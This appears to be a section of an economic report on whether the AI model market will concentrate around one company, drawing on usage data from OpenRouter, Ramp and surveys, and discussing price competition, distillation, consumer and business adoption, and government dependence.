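Falling prices have also made one strong model sufficient for the requests customers used to make. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found that models as good as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because they switched to better models.

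Most usage still doesn't go to the best model. On an ability index from 0 to 1, the models that OpenRouter's customers used in late 2025 averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. About nine-tenths of all tokens went through models scoring 0.6 or less, when the best scored over 0.7. Speed also matters. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap, though never the most capable model. After its release in February 2025, total usage on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with Flash's usage, with little sign that customers had abandoned other models.

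A low price alone attracts fewer customers than one might expect. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same scores, yet open models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that when several hosts run the same open model, a 10% lower price brings a host roughly 11% more usage. These results are consistent with customers first choosing a model for what it can do, then looking for the cheapest host.

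Closed models earn most of the money. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, open models account for 19% of business usage but 4% of spending, so closed models earn about 5.6 times as much per unit of usage. An economic model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts such a split, with users who gain little from each answer choosing the cheap open model and those with more at stake paying for the best.

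### How leads wear off

One company could still sell both the cheap model and the expensive one, as OpenAI does with Sol and Astra. For several companies to stay among the leaders, the leader's advantage must also be temporary.

Published research is one way rivals catch up. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google then had the invention, the money and the computers, and looked like the obvious monopolist. OpenAI and Anthropic built on its design and overtook it. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but a year later Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models that had passed it.

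Matching an old model also gets cheaper over time. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million to train V3, a better model released 21 months later. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million over those 21 months. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of research before the training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that once DeepSeek had done the research, others could copy the result for about $5 million.

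Staff who leave a company take knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. But staff moves can also concentrate an industry. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra describe similar deals between Amazon and Adept, and between Google and Character.ai.

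Companies can also catch up by training on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reuters later reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, these documents show that distillation has spread from research into mainstream industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material.

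Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power, and it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. American companies are also getting better at preventing it, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that these defences and tighter chip controls could leave Chinese models nine months behind. The best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in early December. A nine-month lead would still be temporary, but the leader would have three times as long to profit from it.

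### What consumers use

Counts of consumer use in 2026 differ widely. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports website visits estimated by the analytics company Similarweb. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports figures from the marketing agency Graphite, which also include mobile apps. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) covers the prompts that a large panel of volunteers typed. The table's last column gives the effective number of assistants, calculated from their shares in the same way as the effective number of developers in the first section.

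| What is counted | Months of 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | September | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 2.6 |
| Website and mobile app sessions | July to September | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Prompts | June | 50% | 30% | 11% | about 2.8 |

ChatGPT leads on every measure. Its share of website visits fell 15 points in eleven months, to 71.8% in October 2025, because other assistants grew faster. Its own visits still grew slightly from January to September.

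Graphite's figures, which make ChatGPT look close to a monopoly, may miss much of Gemini's use. They imply about 3.8 billion Gemini sessions a month. If 2.6 billion were website visits, only 1.2 billion are left for an app that had more than 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025. That is fewer than two sessions per user per month, which seems too low, perhaps because many people reach Gemini through Android or other Google products. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) adds that the count leaves out desktop apps, and that Graphite sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers.

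Many people have tried more than one assistant. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. The Next Web (2026) reports that 49% of adults used any chatbot, so the average user used about 2.4. But "ever use" includes occasional use, and Fortune (2026) cites app data in which only one AI user in five uses several apps.

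PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) argues that people switch assistants according to the task, but its figures barely support this. For shopping, 60% use ChatGPT and 57% use Gemini; for entertainment and hobbies, 65% use ChatGPT and 59% use Gemini. If people were choosing by task, we would expect one assistant to be well ahead for shopping and the other for entertainment.

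### What businesses buy

Businesses are more likely to pay several suppliers. Ramp, a company that handles corporate payments, tracks which AI providers its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI from any company. The share paying both leaders was therefore at least

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%,

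which is half of all the firms that paid for AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) dates the change of leader to April. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached 6.3% in October, up from 4.1% a month before. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and these figures count customers and not the amounts they spend.

Two investors' estimates of business spending on models put different companies in the lead. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies and put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at 56%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The gap of about ten months between the surveys doesn't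 explain the difference, because Menlo's figures for the previous year already had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 40% to 27%. The two firms covered different companies and kinds of spending, but each found the company it had invested in ahead, so I would trust Ramp's payment records more.

In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of the companies used three or more model families. Companies that use several can still rely on some more than others. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies each named one main platform for building agents. OpenAI's came first with 33%, then Google's with 24% and Anthropic's with 11%.

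Demirer and colleagues found stronger evidence of reliance on one model. The share of Azure's business customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms put over 90% of their usage on a single model, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mainly experimenting. However, Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time and none of Anthropic's, so a firm that also used Claude through another service would still appear to rely on OpenAI.

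Customers who use only one model can still keep its price down if they are able to switch. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, so market shares could move within months if those businesses changed supplier.

### Different strengths

A model can dominate one kind of work without dominating the market. On OpenRouter in 2025, the effective number of developers was about 1.25 for translation and between 2 and 3.3 for programming, health and marketing. It was higher across all uses combined because different companies led in different uses. At the end of the year, Google had the leading model in just over half of 12 categories. Anthropic led in programming until xAI released a fast, cheap coding model in August.

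Coding has since become businesses' largest paid use of AI. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies take 70% of that money. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in chatbots, customer support and finding information inside a company.

Some customers seem to want a better version of the model they already have. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of the main rival models barely changed. Some of this shift may have come from app developers replacing one Claude model with the next without considering alternatives.

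These strengths don't protect a company for long. The study of leaderboards in the first section found that developers improve most where they trail. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI is following Anthropic's path of starting with a coding tool and then adding a popular agent for everyday tasks.

### Governments and dependence

Politics would probably keep some rival models in use even if one became much better than the rest. Anthropic restricts access to Claude by region, and the United States limits the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. The Chinese government encourages distillation, which can reduce reliance on American technology, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Chinese-made Huawei chips. Other governments face a milder version of the same problem, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives them a framework for deciding whether to buy or build a model.

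A supplier can also prohibit some uses of its AI. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A government department that wants AI for a prohibited use needs another supplier.

A government can keep a national model going, but that doesn't make the model good or persuade anyone to use it. Large organisations also have reasons to stay with few suppliers. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65% of companies preferred established vendors, partly because those vendors' products were easier to buy and to connect to existing systems.

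### Why similarity doesn't pick a winner

If two models are equally good, customers have no reason to abandon one for the other, and they can easily leave whichever company raises its price. Some people argue that one model will win because models are becoming alike, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

If two companies sell identical products and each spends $1 to serve a customer, they will undercut each other until the price is about $1. Economists call this extreme case Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in 2024, when the top two models were 17 rating points apart and observers thought prices barely covered the cost of answering questions.

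Similarity between models can still lead indirectly to a single winner. At a price of $1, neither company recovers what it spent on training, so the one with less money may have to give up, and the survivor can then raise its price. Menlo Ventures estimates that each dollar spent on developing models in 2026 is generating $1.70 of revenue. If answering customers' requests takes more than 41% of that revenue (0.70/1.70), the industry is not yet covering its costs, and investors are paying for some of the competition.

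How alike models are depends on what researchers compare. Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024 that models' internal representations converge as the models improve, even when one learns from images and another from text. A representation is the set of numbers a model turns an input into, and two models are alike in this sense if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. The highest agreement between image and text models was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong or weak.

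Models also make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since certain wrong answers are tempting to any reader.

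Shared mistakes weaken one reason for using several models. If two models each get 80% of answers right and fail independently, at least one of them is right 96% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the figure stays at 80%, and no way of choosing between their answers can beat it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* calls this kind of limit a "co-failure ceiling" in its subtitle. But a customer who gains nothing from using both models can still swap one for the other, so shared mistakes may strengthen price competition.

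### What could still produce one winner

Training could become so expensive that only one company could afford it, although the market is currently large enough to pay for several companies' training runs. If this were happening, training costs would grow faster than revenue for several years and companies near the frontier would drop out. The number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number offering open ones reached 75. The flat closed-model count could be an early sign of a barrier to newcomers, but it doesn't show that leading companies are dropping out.

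Default placement can win users without a better model. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (2026) reports that Meta AI grew from 384 million monthly users to 1.2 billion in 18 months inside Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. For now, defaults help divide the market because Meta, Google and Microsoft each promote an assistant in their own products. Stored personal data could matter more, because an assistant that already has data on someone's files, contacts and habits may be more useful than an equally capable rival without it.

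Personal data does not seem to be locking people in to one assistant. If it were, long-standing users would stay when a better rival appeared and fewer people would use several assistants, so new models would hardly change market shares. Instead, ChatGPT's share of prompts in Comscore's panel fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026.

A shortage of chips would favour whichever developer had secured the most. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. That dominance doesn't by itself favour any one developer, because Nvidia sells to most of the leading ones. Signs that a shortage was favouring one developer would be its share of the world's AI computing power rising year after year, and rivals delaying models because they can't get chips. Such delays have reportedly begun in China, where Zhipu AI has postponed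 releases. In the United States, SpaceXAI has an immense advantage in computing power, according to Kharazian, but far fewer of Ramp's customers pay it than pay Anthropic or OpenAI.

AI that speeds up its developer's own research could matter more than any of these, because the advantage would compound. Suppose a company is three months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research. If its rivals stay at the old speed, it gains an extra month of ordinary progress every month and is 15 months ahead after a year. If they use their own AI to reach 1.8 times the old speed, its lead is only 5.4 months. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled therefore can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away, unless someone measures its rivals in the same way. Clearer evidence would be a lead that grew over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, while competitors took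 longer to match each new generation.
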